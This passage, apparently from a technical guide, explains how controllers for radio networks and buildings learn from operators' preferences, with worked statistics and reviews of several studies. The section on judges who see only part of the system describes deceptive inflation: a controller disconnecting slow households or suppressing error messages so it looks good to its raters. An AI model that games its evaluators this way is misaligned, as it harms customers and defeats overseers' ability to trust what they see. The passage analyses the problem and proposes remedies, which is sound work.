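PreSA was safer in every group but earned less reward. In the SafetyGym group, its average cost exceeded the limit. The paper's main text reports 0.78 for this group, but that figure covers only ten selected tasks.

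Gong and colleagues then collected answers from people for two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People who did not know which method had produced each drive rated 85% of PreSA's drives as safe, compared with 63% for Safe RLHF, and also preferred PreSA on task completion. They rated 77% of drives as safe for a third controller, which learned from a single question about overall performance, including safety.

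This supports asking about safety separately, but the test used only ten drives per method across three training runs, so the gap between 85% and 77% could be chance. Even with PreSA, about one drive in seven was unsafe. People gave each kind of answer in a separate session, with the segments reordered, to reduce the influence of one judgement on the next.

### Written rules need measurements

A learned cost predicts whether the people who supplied the labels would accept a segment. Their judgement is the best standard available for an unwritten norm, such as how much backup a hospital needs. The power cap has a better standard, because it is a number in the licence and can be checked with a meter. Labels made without reading the meter don't measure compliance, and if operators do read it before labelling each hour, the program could read it directly and avoid their mistakes.

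Low and colleagues caution that their learned costs are a substitute useful for control but do not necessarily recover the true cost. A breach rate that is low for a robot simulator can also be high by legal standards. In the study by Chirra and colleagues, the tasks with the best results had breach rates of 0.01% to 0.06% of steps. At a rate of 0.05%, a controller that acts once a second would be in breach for about 43 seconds a day.

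The radio engineer can use both kinds of limit. The filter uses meter readings to enforce the power cap. During training, the learned cost, which has its own threshold and multiplier, discourages risky gaps in coverage. A regulator who asks about the cap should get the power measurements and the statistical tests described in a later section.

### When breaches are rare

Operators of a well-run network will find few unacceptable hours to label. If one hour in 1,000 is unacceptable, 2,000 labelled hours will contain two on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. A model that accepted every hour would be right 99.9% of the time but useless as a limit, because it would never reject an unacceptable hour.

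Giving the rare label more weight ensures that it affects what the model learns. When Gong and colleagues removed this weighting from PreSA on four tasks, the average cost rose from 0.29 to 3.72. However, safe segments were the rarer kind on three of those tasks, and each dataset contained thousands of unsafe ones. With only two unacceptable hours, extra weight cannot supply examples of the many other ways an hour could go wrong.

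Labelling the runs whose estimated cost is most uncertain also helps. With 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS exceeded the limit on none of 12 tasks when it selected runs this way, and on two when it selected them at random. But the runs came from controllers that were still learning and often made mistakes. An infrastructure company would have to produce such mistakes in a simulator, and the simulator would have to reproduce whatever makes them unacceptable.

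Lindner and colleagues propose a way to learn limits from safe behaviour alone. Suppose operators have approved three ways of running the network at night. The first averages 2 sleeping cells and 5 restarts, the second 4 and 30, and the third 10 and 5. If each unwritten limit applies to a weighted sum of these averages, any mixture of the three is also safe. A new policy that averages 6 sleeping cells and 15 restarts is safe because it lies inside the triangle formed by the three approved points, so its averages match those of some mixture.

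A policy with 10 sleeping cells and 30 restarts lies outside the triangle, so the approved examples do not show whether it is acceptable. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set larger than the triangle is certain to be safe. The method needs no examples of breaches, but its guarantee again covers only averages. A policy inside the triangle could still cause 60 restarts in a single night, which the operators might never have accepted.

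## Handling operators who disagree, make mistakes or cannot see enough

Learned rewards and costs depend on operators' answers, which often conflict. Suppose a reward model fitted to several hundred comparisons predicts a 90% chance that an operator will choose segment B over segment A, but the next operator chooses A. The operator may have pressed the wrong button. The screen may show total speed in large figures, which draws everybody towards A. The operator may believe that the town centre matters more than the outskirts. Or the screen may leave out dropped calls, so the operator can't see how bad A was for the outskirts.

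Collecting more answers of the same kind reliably helps only in the first case.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The same person answers the same question differently on another day | Ask again and let the errors average out |
| Systematic bias | Answers are consistent, but shift when the layout or wording changes | Change the screen or the question |
| Real disagreement | Each person is consistent, but people or departments differ | Record who answered, and let management decide |
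| Missing information | Answers change once people see another measurement | Show the measurement, or accept "can't tell" as an answer |

### Asking the same question twice

Repeated questions separate slips from disagreement. If an operator picks the segment they really prefer with probability $p$, independently each time, they will answer the same question the same way twice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

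With $p = 0.9$ this is 82%. An operator who repeats 82% of their answers is therefore making slips about 10% of the time.

Two such operators with the same preferences should also agree with each other on 82% of pairs. Suppose they agree on only 60%. If $d$ is the share of pairs on which their real preferences differ, then

$$0.82\,(1-d) + 0.18\,d = 0.60$$

which gives $d \approx 0.34$. They really differ on about a third of the pairs, and asking them again will not change that.

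The calculation is rough, because people make mistakes more often on close pairs than on obvious ones. Operators who remember their first answer will also look more consistent than they are. The engineer should wait a few weeks before repeating a pair and swap its left and right segments. The swap also reveals anyone who tends to pick the left one.

### The scripted teachers of B-Pref

The simplest scripted teacher always picks the segment with the higher true reward. In 2021, Lee, Smith, Dragan and Abbeel published *B-Pref*, a benchmark whose scripted teachers behave less perfectly. They do so in five ways:

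- A stochastic teacher chooses at random, with better odds for the better segment.
- A myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of a segment.
- A teacher that makes mistakes reverses a fixed share of its answers.
- A teacher that skips gives no answer when neither segment is good enough.
- A teacher that allows ties calls two segments equal when their totals are close.

One formula, a variant of the Bradley-Terry model, covers the first two:

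$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,(r^B_t - r^A_t)\bigr)}$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a segment, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the better segment. If the two segments' total rewards differ by 1 and $\gamma = 1$, the teacher is right 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time with $\beta = 5$. Here $\gamma$ shrinks earlier rewards instead of later ones. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a one-hour radio segment, an outage halfway through counts only about 17% as much as one in the last second.

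*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) cites the B-Pref experiments, in which reversing just 10% of the answers was enough to make controllers perform poorly.

But all five teachers calculate their answers from the same true reward, with every measurement available to them. They therefore share the same priorities, and none misses a dropped call because the screen does not show it. The teacher that makes mistakes is as likely to confuse a blackout with normal service as to confuse two nearly identical evenings. A controller that copes with these teachers has been tested on random mistakes, short memory and missing answers, but not on real disagreement or incomplete information.

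### How people's labels compare

People compared recordings of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, and Yang and colleagues checked their labels against the task's written reward. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time on one dataset and 55% on another, while random labels would contradict it about 50% of the time.

Luu and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they tested their method of extending a few labels to thousands of pairs. Controllers trained on people's labels averaged 75.5 across seven datasets, compared with 78.6 for those trained on scripted labels. Four participants without a robotics background supplied the human labels for the four robot-arm tasks, and those for the other three datasets came from earlier research.

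Luu and colleagues also trained controllers on the same recordings, some with the true reward and others with a reward of zero at every step. The table groups their results. Scores for the walking and hopping robots use a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, and scores for the robot arms are success rates in percent.

| Datasets | Zero reward | People's labels | Scripted labels | True reward |
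|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with a walking robot | 60.1 | 75.1 | 87.2 | 91.3 |
| Other five | 51.8 | 75.6 | 75.2 | 77.7 |
| All seven | 54.2 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 81.6 |

The gap between people's labels and scripted ones comes entirely from the walking robot. On the other five datasets, people's labels did as well as scripted ones. The zero-reward column shows how much a controller can learn just by staying close to good recordings. On one of the walking datasets, a reward of zero led to a score of 100.7, while people's labels led to 90.8, so those labels may have made the controller worse.

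On the pen task, Yang and colleagues' controllers scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two datasets despite the contradictory labels. These scores do not show that the labels were informative, because the program also partly imitated the recordings.

### Was the person wrong, or the reward?

Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise and conclude that poor labels are the main limit on their method's performance in the pen tasks. To support this, they randomly flipped labels for a simulated four-legged robot. Their method and a rival method both performed much worse as the share of flipped labels approached 50%.

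But random flips are a poor model for the pen data. People who answer carelessly, or can't tell the segments apart, should contradict the reward about half the time. A rate of 60% suggests that people were following some other standard, such as how smooth the movement looked. It could also be chance if there were few labels. With 100 labels, guessing would produce at least 60 contradictions about 3% of the time, and at least 55 about 18% of the time.

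There is better evidence that people's labels can work better than scripted ones, as they did for one robot in the 2017 experiments. Luu and colleagues found that scripted labels were ineffective on one dataset with a hopping robot, even in large quantities. When they used people's labels instead, the controller scored 91.1, compared with 87.5 for one trained on the true reward.

In infrastructure, the written reward may be wrong, so the engineer should not use it to judge whether operators' choices are correct. If the reward is total speed, every operator who chooses B over A contradicts it. An analyst who counted those choices as errors would discard the operators' main complaint about the reward.

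To distinguish slips from a missing term in the reward, the engineer can show the same people the contradictory pairs again. Slips will mostly disappear the second time. If the contradictions persist, the engineer should look for what the pairs have in common. For example, if the speed on the outskirts differs sharply in 40 of 50 contradictory pairs but in only a quarter of all pairs, the reward is probably missing a term for that speed. The operators' reasons for their choices can confirm this.

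### What a vote can fix

When slips are the problem, several operators can answer the same question and the majority decides. If three operators are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

Five operators would raise this to 84%. Improving from 70% to 78% requires three answers per pair instead of one, so the engineer might prefer to use the other two on new pairs. The reward model averages over errors anyway, and it can learn more from a two-to-one split than from a single majority label.

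Shared bias limits how much voting can improve accuracy. Suppose the screen misleads people on one pair in five, so that each operator is right 30% of the time on those pairs, 80% on the rest and 70% overall. On the misleading pairs, a majority of three is right 22% of the time, less often than a single operator. Across all pairs, the majority is right 76% of the time. With a hundred operators, the majority would be right on almost all the ordinary pairs and wrong on almost all the misleading ones, so overall accuracy would level off at about 80%. Improving the screen would remove this limit without adding operators.

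### A cycle that no reward can fit

Voting also assumes that there is a right answer. Suppose one person from each of three departments ranks the segments of the radio network:

- Service staff care most about the slower area, so they rank B first, then C, then A.
- Energy staff rank C first, then A, then B, in order of electricity used.
- Compliance staff want a wide margin below the power cap. All three segments kept to it, but A had the widest margin and C the narrowest, so they rank A first, then B, then C.

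Energy and compliance staff outvote service staff and put A ahead of B. Service and compliance staff put B ahead of C. Service and energy staff put C ahead of A. A reward that matched all three votes would need

$$\hat R(A) > \hat R(B) > \hat R(C) > \hat R(A)$$

which is impossible. The best fit gives all three segments the same total, so the controller has no reason to prefer any of them. Nobody has made a mistake, and each person's own ranking is perfectly consistent.

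The result, and therefore the fitted reward, also depends on who is at work. If the compliance officer is on leave, C wins three of its four remaining votes and comes first. Without the energy staff, B comes first, and without the service staff, A does.

### Learning a separate reward for each group

One alternative to forcing a compromise is to learn what each group wants. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a method called PREC that sorts people into groups while it learns. The engineer chooses the number of groups, and the program repeats two steps:

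1. It assigns each person to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's labels.
2. It refits each group's reward model, mostly to its own members' labels. Everyone else's labels get a small weight, so that a group with few members does not overfit.

Small differences in fit compound across labels. If one model assigns each of a person's 50 labels a probability of 80% and another assigns each 70%, the first assigns the whole set a probability about 800 times higher.

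Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 scripted users and four simulated robots. The users differed in how they weighted three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stable posture and a regular gait, and each marked 50 or 100 recordings as good or bad. With three or five groups, PREC produced higher average satisfaction than one controller for everybody or one per user, and it did better for the worst-off 30% of users. A model for each user had too few labels to learn from, and a single model had to average over conflicting labels. PREC's advantage largely persisted when errors of the kinds used in B-Pref altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

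Since the town centre and the outskirts share one network, the company could run only one of the resulting controllers at a time. The method would still help reveal a conflict, because management could compare two or three controllers instead of many contradictory answers. The engineer should try different numbers of groups, since two people out of 30 who share an unusual but sound view may not get their own group.

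### Hidden context

Answers can also conflict because they depend on something the reward model does not receive as an input. In the hospital example, operators let the spare radio cells sleep on calm nights but not in storms. Suppose sleeping is 1 point better than staying on during a calm night and 10 points worse during a stormy one. The operators know the weather and always answer correctly, but the program does not record the weather.

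If 80% of the nights are calm, the program sees operators choosing sleep 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives sleep a lead of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ points. But the average value of sleeping is

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$$

so the controller learns the wrong policy from faultless answers.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem and proves that ordinary preference learning with hidden context ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that in effect counts how often each option beats the others, regardless of how much is at stake in each case. The paper's definition of hidden context includes who is answering, so the effect of the holiday rota is another example.

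They propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded affects the answers, and a cautious controller can choose the option with the best low-end score. The engineer still cannot tell from the comparisons that a storm makes sleeping 10 points worse rather than 2. If the engineer can find the missing factor, in this case the weather, it is better to add it to the reward model's inputs.

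### Judges who see only part of the system

In the hospital example, the operators have more information than the program. The reverse is at least as common, because a controller acts on thousands of measurements while an operator sees a few averages.

Suppose ten households on the outskirts are online. Eight get 25 Mbit/s and two, at the edge of coverage, get 5, so the average is 21. If the controller disconnects the two slow households, the average over those still connected rises to 25. An operator who sees only that average will prefer the segment with the disconnections, and the reward model will learn to favour disconnecting slow households.

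Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this deceptive inflation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical study of feedback from people who see only part of what a controller does. The controller learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the person judging it. In one of their examples, a program installs software and suppresses the error messages. Training reinforces whatever gets good marks, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

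In a second failure, called overjustification, the controller sacrifices too much performance to look good. A radio controller might fill the network with test traffic so that the operator's screen always shows a recent, good speed reading. The test traffic takes up capacity that customers could have used.

Lang and colleagues show that a program can sometimes recover the true goal if it has an accurate model of what the judge saw and believed. In other cases, several different rewards fit all possible answers equally well, so even unlimited feedback would not identify the right one. For the radio network, a simpler approach is to show the number of disconnected households next to the average speed. The engineer can also have operators judge a random sample of segments twice, first from the usual screen and then with the full logs and customer complaints. If many answers change, the usual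 screen is inadequate. The controller should also have no influence over which measurements the screen shows.

### Errors that depend on what is shown

Researchers have built filters to remove wrong labels automatically. RIME, a 2024 method, compares each label with the reward model's prediction. It discards some labels that differ greatly from the prediction and reverses others.

Filtering labels by their loss works best when the errors are on easy pairs. If the model gives B a 95% chance of being preferred and the label is A, the loss is $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$, which is easy to spot. If the model gives B a 55% chance, the loss is 0.8 for the wrong label and 0.6 for the right one, so a filter can hardly distinguish them. People are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs like this.

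Li and colleagues tested RIME with scripted errors that depend on the segments shown. In one version, the script reversed the labels of the pairs with the closest predicted totals. In others, it targeted segments that looked alike or that differed in how forcefully the robot moved. The table gives the average return over five runs for two simulated robots, with errors either on the closest pairs or spread at random.

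| Robot and kind of error | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah, closest pairs | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Walker, random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker, closest pairs | 918 | 674 | 498 | 113 |

For HalfCheetah, errors on close pairs did much more damage than random ones, especially at high rates. For Walker, they were usually less harmful, although results varied widely between runs. Errors that depended on both closeness and another feature were often even harder to filter. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. Across the different kinds and rates of error, RIME did not come first in 94% of cases for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for a four-legged robot.

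The test on close pairs is harsher than real confusion, because the script got every one of the closest pairs wrong, whereas a person who can't distinguish two segments will guess and be right about half the time. The script also used the reward model to measure closeness, rather than a person's judgment. Li and colleagues leave studies with real users to future work. Still, their results are a good reason to test an automatic filter on the company's own operators before relying on it. A "can't tell" button keeps some of these errors out of the data.

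### Estimating how reliable each person is

Another approach looks for unreliable people instead of unreliable labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and learn it together with the reward:

$$P_k(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (\hat R(B) - \hat R(A))}}$$

If B's total is 1 higher than A's, an expert with a trust value of 1 chooses B 73% of the time. An expert with a value of 0 is guessing, so the program ignores the answers. An expert with a value of −1 chooses B only 27% of the time, so the program counts each of that expert's choices as evidence for the other option.

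Reversing the answers of an expert who is consistently wrong can recover useful information. In one simulated robot-arm task, one of four scripted experts consistently favoured the worse segment. The new method succeeded in about 85% of attempts, while PEBBLE, which treats all experts alike, almost never did. The experts did not need to label the same pairs, because they all shared one reward model.

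#### When the minority is right

The formula has a serious ambiguity because reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predicted answers unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero, so the larger group determines the sign of the reward.

Hosseini and colleagues describe their approach as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". They tested this with 200 training runs for each mixture of scripted experts. The program found the right reward in every run when three experts were reliable and one favoured the worse segment, but in none when one was reliable and three favoured the worse segment.

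These two results are the same because in both, the program sides with three experts who agree against one who says the opposite. No method could determine from the labels alone which side was right. The researchers knew only because they had written the true reward.

Suppose three operators in the town centre prefer segments like A, and a field engineer who visits the outskirts prefers segments like B. If the engineer disagrees with the operators on every pair, the program will give the engineer a negative trust value. It will then count each choice of B by the engineer as further evidence for A, which is worse than the engineer simply being outvoted.

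Colleagues seldom disagree about everything, so the field engineer would more likely agree with the others on most pairs and differ only when the outskirts suffer. The trust value would then stay positive, and the report on expert reliability would show nothing unusual. But the majority would still prevail on the pairs where the field engineer knows most. A single trust value per person cannot capture that someone judges some questions better than others. Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent trust to future work.

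Reliability estimates are safer when based on pairs with undisputed answers, such as a brief slowdown versus a blackout. Someone who often gets these wrong has probably misunderstood the task or the screen, and the engineer can reduce the weight of that person's answers until the problem is fixed. Disagreement about A and B should not reduce anyone's weight. The program should not reverse an employee's answers, because someone who consistently says the opposite of everyone else either has mixed up the buttons or has a reason the company needs to hear.

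### A procedure for conflicting answers

1. Repeat about one question in ten after a few weeks, with the segments swapped. A hundred repeats will measure an agreement rate of 82% to within about eight percentage points.
2. Have at least two people from each department answer a common set of questions, including some undisputed pairs. Compare how often people agree with themselves, with their own department and with other departments.
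3. Store each answer with the person's role, a short reason, what the screen showed, and conditions such as the weather or an event in town. Without these records, nobody can later separate a conflict of values from hidden context.
4. Give operators the full logs for a random sample of segments, and ask again. Where their answers change, improve the screen and replace the affected labels.
5. Correct anything that turns out to be bias, and leave ordinary slips in the data for the reward model to average out.
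6. Send the conflicts that remain to management. Managers should see the segments themselves, how each department ranks them and why, and which customers would lose under each choice. The engineer then trains the controller on their decision and files it with the date, the name of the person responsible and the minority's reasons, so that the company can reopen the question if those reasons prove right.

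## Working with slow and scarce feedback

Repeating questions and checking answers against full logs takes operators' time, and they have little to spare. Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to compare two segments from their summary figures, during which the radio controller takes 30 actions. At that rate, 1,000 comparisons take 8 hours and 20 minutes, and repeating one question in ten adds another 50 minutes. An operator who can spare 15 minutes per shift would need 37 shifts to finish.

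| Answers needed | At 30 seconds each | At one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 minutes | 2 months |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 2.7 years |
| 5,500 (one Atari game in the 2017 experiments) | 46 hours | 15 years |

People also lose interest. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that trainers give plenty of feedback at first and very little later. It describes an experiment in which a program was made to behave worse whenever its trainer stopped giving feedback. The program received more feedback but performed worse, and a utility could not use this method on its customers.

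Other feedback arrives too late to show which decision it refers to. If a controller makes one decision per second and a customer calls about a problem that occurred in the past two hours, any of 7,200 decisions could have caused it.

### Spreading a late signal over earlier actions

TAMER, which fits a model to people's scores, allows for slow reactions by dividing each signal among several recent actions. An action's share is the probability that the person meant that action:

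$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f(t)\,dt$$

The action lasts from $t_s$ to $t_e$, and the signal arrives at $t_f$. The delay distribution $f$ gives how likely each reaction time is.

Suppose an operator watches the radio controller live and presses "bad" just as an action ends. The table compares two delay distributions. In the uniform distribution, all delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds are equally likely. The gamma distribution, with shape 2.0 and scale 0.28, has a mean of about half a second.

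| Action ended | Share, uniform | Share, gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Just now | 21% | 87% |
| 1 second ago | 26% | 12% |
| 2 seconds ago | 26% | 0.6% |
| 3 seconds ago | 26% | 0.03% |

In Li and colleagues' version, an action's label is the sum of its shares of all the signals. An action with a share of about 26% in each of two "bad" presses, each worth −1, gets a label of about −0.53. Harmless actions also get some of the blame, but at other times they precede praise, so the errors tend to average out with enough signals.

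In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people each spend 15 minutes training a program to play an Atari bowling game. A session typically produced about 1,000 feedback signals, and six of the nine programs ended up playing better than their trainers. The uniform distribution worked better than the gamma one for assigning credit to past actions, probably because trainers waited to see how many pins fell. Their signals came two to four seconds after the relevant action. The gamma distribution gives actions that old less than 1% of the credit, while the uniform one gives them about half.

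The right delay distribution therefore depends on the task. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, calls the best choice unclear and largely unexplored, and *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) still used the original gamma distribution. Ignoring the delay is worse. In a maze experiment in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), adding feedback directly to the reward helped when the feedback arrived immediately, but gave no clear advantage over learning without feedback when it was delayed.

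If a complaint covers the past two hours, each action would get 0.014% of the blame. Ruling out the harmless actions would take an enormous number of complaints, and a network might get only a few a day. The delay between a fault and a complaint also follows no fixed pattern. A household that loses its connection may be unable to complain until it returns, so the worst faults can have the longest delays. The cause may also be many small decisions over an evening rather than one bad action.

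A complaint is more useful for showing where to look in the logs. If the customer can place the fault within a ten-minute period, an operator has 600 decisions to review, and a record of dropped calls may reduce that number. The operator can then mark the actions that caused the fault.

### Operators who step in late

Overrides can be late too, even when the operator is watching, because the operator might wait to see whether the controller recovers by itself. If the controller has used up its spare power by minute 40 and the operator takes over at minute 45, the override shows how to manage a shortage but not how to avoid one.

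In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of delayed takeovers on training controllers for a simulated humanoid robot, using a program as the expert. They trained controllers on three equally large sets of takeovers. The average return was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

One remedy is to ask people how late each takeover was. People supervised a simulated car and rated their own takeovers on a four-level scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. The program treats the moments before a takeover as worse than any stretch of driving in which an equally or more alert expert did not take over. It fits a cost function to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, then trains the controller to avoid high-cost actions.

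On a simulated motorway, 34% of the resulting controllers' drives ended early, for example in a crash. The rate was 85% for controllers that only imitated the experts' actions, and 83% for a method that also used 2,200 human comparisons. Some of the improvement came from extra unsupervised drives, without which the rate was 50%. The gains were smaller at a roundabout and a junction. Still, a rating takes an operator only a few seconds and can wait until the end of the shift.

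### Late measurements

Measurements can also arrive late, but this problem is easier because nobody has to guess what a person had in mind. *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* (Wu, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a radio testbed, where the data rate fell only some time after a user's bandwidth had dropped to zero. A program that pairs every reward with the latest action would attribute the drop in data rate to the wrong action.

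Wu and colleagues train a neural network on past delays to predict the next one. If the predicted delay is five steps, the program moves the reward back to the action taken five steps earlier and learns from the corrected record. In simulations based on delays from the testbed, this reduced violations of latency limits by up to 25%.

The study involved no human feedback, and its method would not work for complaints because the predictor needs examples of true delays. A network can obtain these by timestamping its commands and measurements, but no log records which decision a customer was unhappy about.

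### Fewer questions, asked later

Recorded segments remove most of the uncertainty about which actions a late judgement refers to. An operator who compares Tuesday's segments on Friday is still judging Tuesday's actions. Operators can also answer questions when the control room is quiet, pause a recording or ask a colleague.

Waiting until Friday is a problem because the controller may have changed by then. Asking all the questions in advance does not solve this, since doing so in the 2017 experiments led to endless Pong rallies. The engineer could instead collect 100 answers a week, which takes 50 minutes, and retrain the controller after each batch.

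The program can also skip questions whose answers it can already predict. Tekler, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls*, tested this with data from 58 people who had spent a day in a test room in Singapore. The researchers changed the temperature or air speed every half hour, asked whether people wanted it cooler, warmer or unchanged, and collected 1,563 usable answers.

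A building simulation then used the stored answers. At each step, several models predicted how six occupants would answer, and the program looked up the stored answers for which their predictions differed most. This method matched a model trained on all the answers while using 31% fewer labels.

Tekler and colleagues also report a 1.3% increase in energy savings, which does not match their other figures. Compared with a fixed setting of 27 °C, the building used 4.6% less energy with selected questions and 3.5% less with all of them, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. The extra saving came from the first weeks, when the program with fewer answers set warmer temperatures, before both programs settled on 27.9 °C. During those weeks, an average of 98.3% of occupants were predicted to be comfortable with selected questions and 99.5% with all of them, so the early saving may have reduced comfort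 somewhat.

A 31% reduction would cut the time for 1,000 comparisons from 8 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 45 minutes, which is still far too much for someone who gives one answer a day. Unless a language model answers in the operators' place, the program has to learn something simpler than a complete reward.

### Tuning a few settings

Most controllers have a few settings that strongly affect the result, such as the lowest temperature a building allows. An engineer can leave the rest of the controller alone and use operators' answers to tune only those. Preferential Bayesian optimisation does this by tracking which levels of satisfaction are still plausible for each setting. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, use a version with five steps:

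1. The program assumes that every setting has a hidden satisfaction score and that similar settings have similar scores. Any sufficiently smooth curve through the settings is a candidate.
2. The controller runs with one setting for a day. The occupant then says whether that day was better than the day before.
3. The program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how probable each curve makes the answers so far. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and keeps every curve whose total is within a chosen margin of the best.
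4. For each possible setting, it finds the largest improvement over the current day that any remaining curve allows. It tries the setting with the largest possible improvement next.
5. The new answer changes the totals, and the program repeats steps 3 and 4.

Suppose the radio controller has one adjustable setting, its target speed on the outskirts, and the operators consider only three curves. The last two columns give the totals from step 3.

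| Curve | 10 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s | 30 Mbit/s | Total after day 2 | Total after day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More is better | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.31 | −1.63 |
| The middle is best | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Less is better | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.31 | −1.63 |

The controller uses 10 Mbit/s on day 1 and 20 on day 2, and the operator prefers day 2. With a margin of 1, the program drops "less is better". If more is better, a setting of 30 could improve satisfaction by another point, so the program tries it on day 3.

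The operator prefers day 2 to day 3. Only "the middle is best" now remains within the margin, so the program returns to 20. This optimism leads the program to try promising settings that it has little data on, and a disappointing day corrects it. One mistaken answer does not rule out a curve permanently, because the program recalculates every total from all the answers.

Many other versions use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts satisfaction with each setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. They also try settings with high predicted satisfaction or high uncertainty.

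### Two months in a simulated building

Wang and colleagues tuned two settings in a simulated commercial building: the lowest daytime temperature, between 20 and 26 °C, and the heating price above which the controller could let the temperature drop to 20 °C. The tuning used one comparison a day for two months, which would have taken a real occupant about half an hour in total to answer.

A program simulated two kinds of occupant, one who cared only about heating costs and one who cared only about comfort. For the first, costs fell by up to 18.6% compared with the building's standard controller. For the second, comfort improved by 23% in the best of eight runs, each from a different starting point.

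The method takes each day's average outdoor temperature as an input so that it can learn different settings for cold and mild weather. This made little difference for the cost-conscious occupant, because the cheapest settings were the same in all weather. It mattered a great deal for the comfort-focused occupant, for whom a version without the outdoor temperature did worse than the standard controller in several of the eight runs.

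However, the comfort test strongly favoured a method with that input. One term in the simulated occupant's formula put the ideal indoor temperature 20 degrees above the outdoor average, or 15 °C when the outdoor average is −5 °C. Missing this ideal by one degree added as much discomfort as the highest possible value of the formula's other term, a standard comfort measure. Few real people would want an office at 15 °C, even though they dress more warmly in winter.

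### An answer at every step

Preferential Bayesian optimisation treats a day as a finished trial. Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, propose a simpler method that adjusts a setting while the building is still responding to the last change. At each step, the controller adds a small random nudge to the setting and asks whether the result is better than the previous one. It then updates the setting $u$:

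$$u_{k+1} = u_k + \frac{\eta}{2\delta}\, y_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the direction of the nudge and $\delta$ its size. The answer $y_k$ is 1 for "better" and −1 for "worse", and $\eta$ controls the size of the update. Suppose a heating setting is 21 °C, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.5. The controller tries 21.5 °C. The setting then becomes 21.1 °C if the occupant says "better" and 20.9 °C if the answer is "worse".

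Wang and colleagues prove that the system stays stable on average and that the setting approaches the best one, up to an error that depends on the nudges and on how slowly the system responds. The proof assumes that the equipment settles quickly enough when its setting is held fixed. It also assumes strong convexity, which here means that there is a single best setting and dissatisfaction rises ever more steeply with distance from it.

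The method reached the best temperature in a simulated building after careful tuning, but the proof does not cover that test because the test's measure of dissatisfaction was not convex. A program supplied all the answers. In the heating example, moving the setting by two degrees takes at least 20 answers, even if every nudge points in the right direction and every answer is correct. An occupant would have to answer one question per step, so the method suits people who can respond continually for a short time. The building would still need a filter to enforce any legal temperature limits.

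### What a few settings cannot express

A controller with only a few adjustable settings cannot learn behaviour that those settings do not describe. The radio operators can raise the target for the outskirts from 10 to 20 Mbit/s, but that will not teach the controller to save power for a football crowd. A single target also cannot favour a street at the edge of coverage over its neighbours. For such changes, the engineer has to add a setting or learn a fuller reward.

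The search quickly gets harder as settings are added. With five possible values each, two settings have 25 combinations and six have 15,625. Smoothness lets the program infer something about combinations it has not tried, but 60 daily answers are too few to search thousands of combinations well.

Each trial also affects real people for a day. In the simulated building, the program raised the minimum temperature one day to learn more, and the heating bill went up. A company should therefore search only settings it has already approved and keep all legal limits in force. It could test the extremes in a simulator first.

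An operator can read a tuned setting, such as a target of 20 Mbit/s, understand it and change it back. This makes tuning a sensible first step when the existing controller is nearly right. If operators keep preferring different settings in situations that the program cannot distinguish, they probably need a richer model.

### When the right answer changes

A well-tuned setting can become outdated. A warmer season, a new electricity tariff or a new shift manager can change which segment operators choose, but each requires a different response.

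Seasonal changes require another input, such as outdoor temperature or the date of a local festival. The old labels remain valid for the conditions in which people gave them. Deleting all labels older than six months would leave none from last winter when the next winter begins.

For tariffs, it helps to keep known costs apart from learned satisfaction. Simonetto, Dall'Anese and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Optimization with User's Feedback*, choose the setting $x$ at time $t$ that maximises

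$$V(x;t) + \mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

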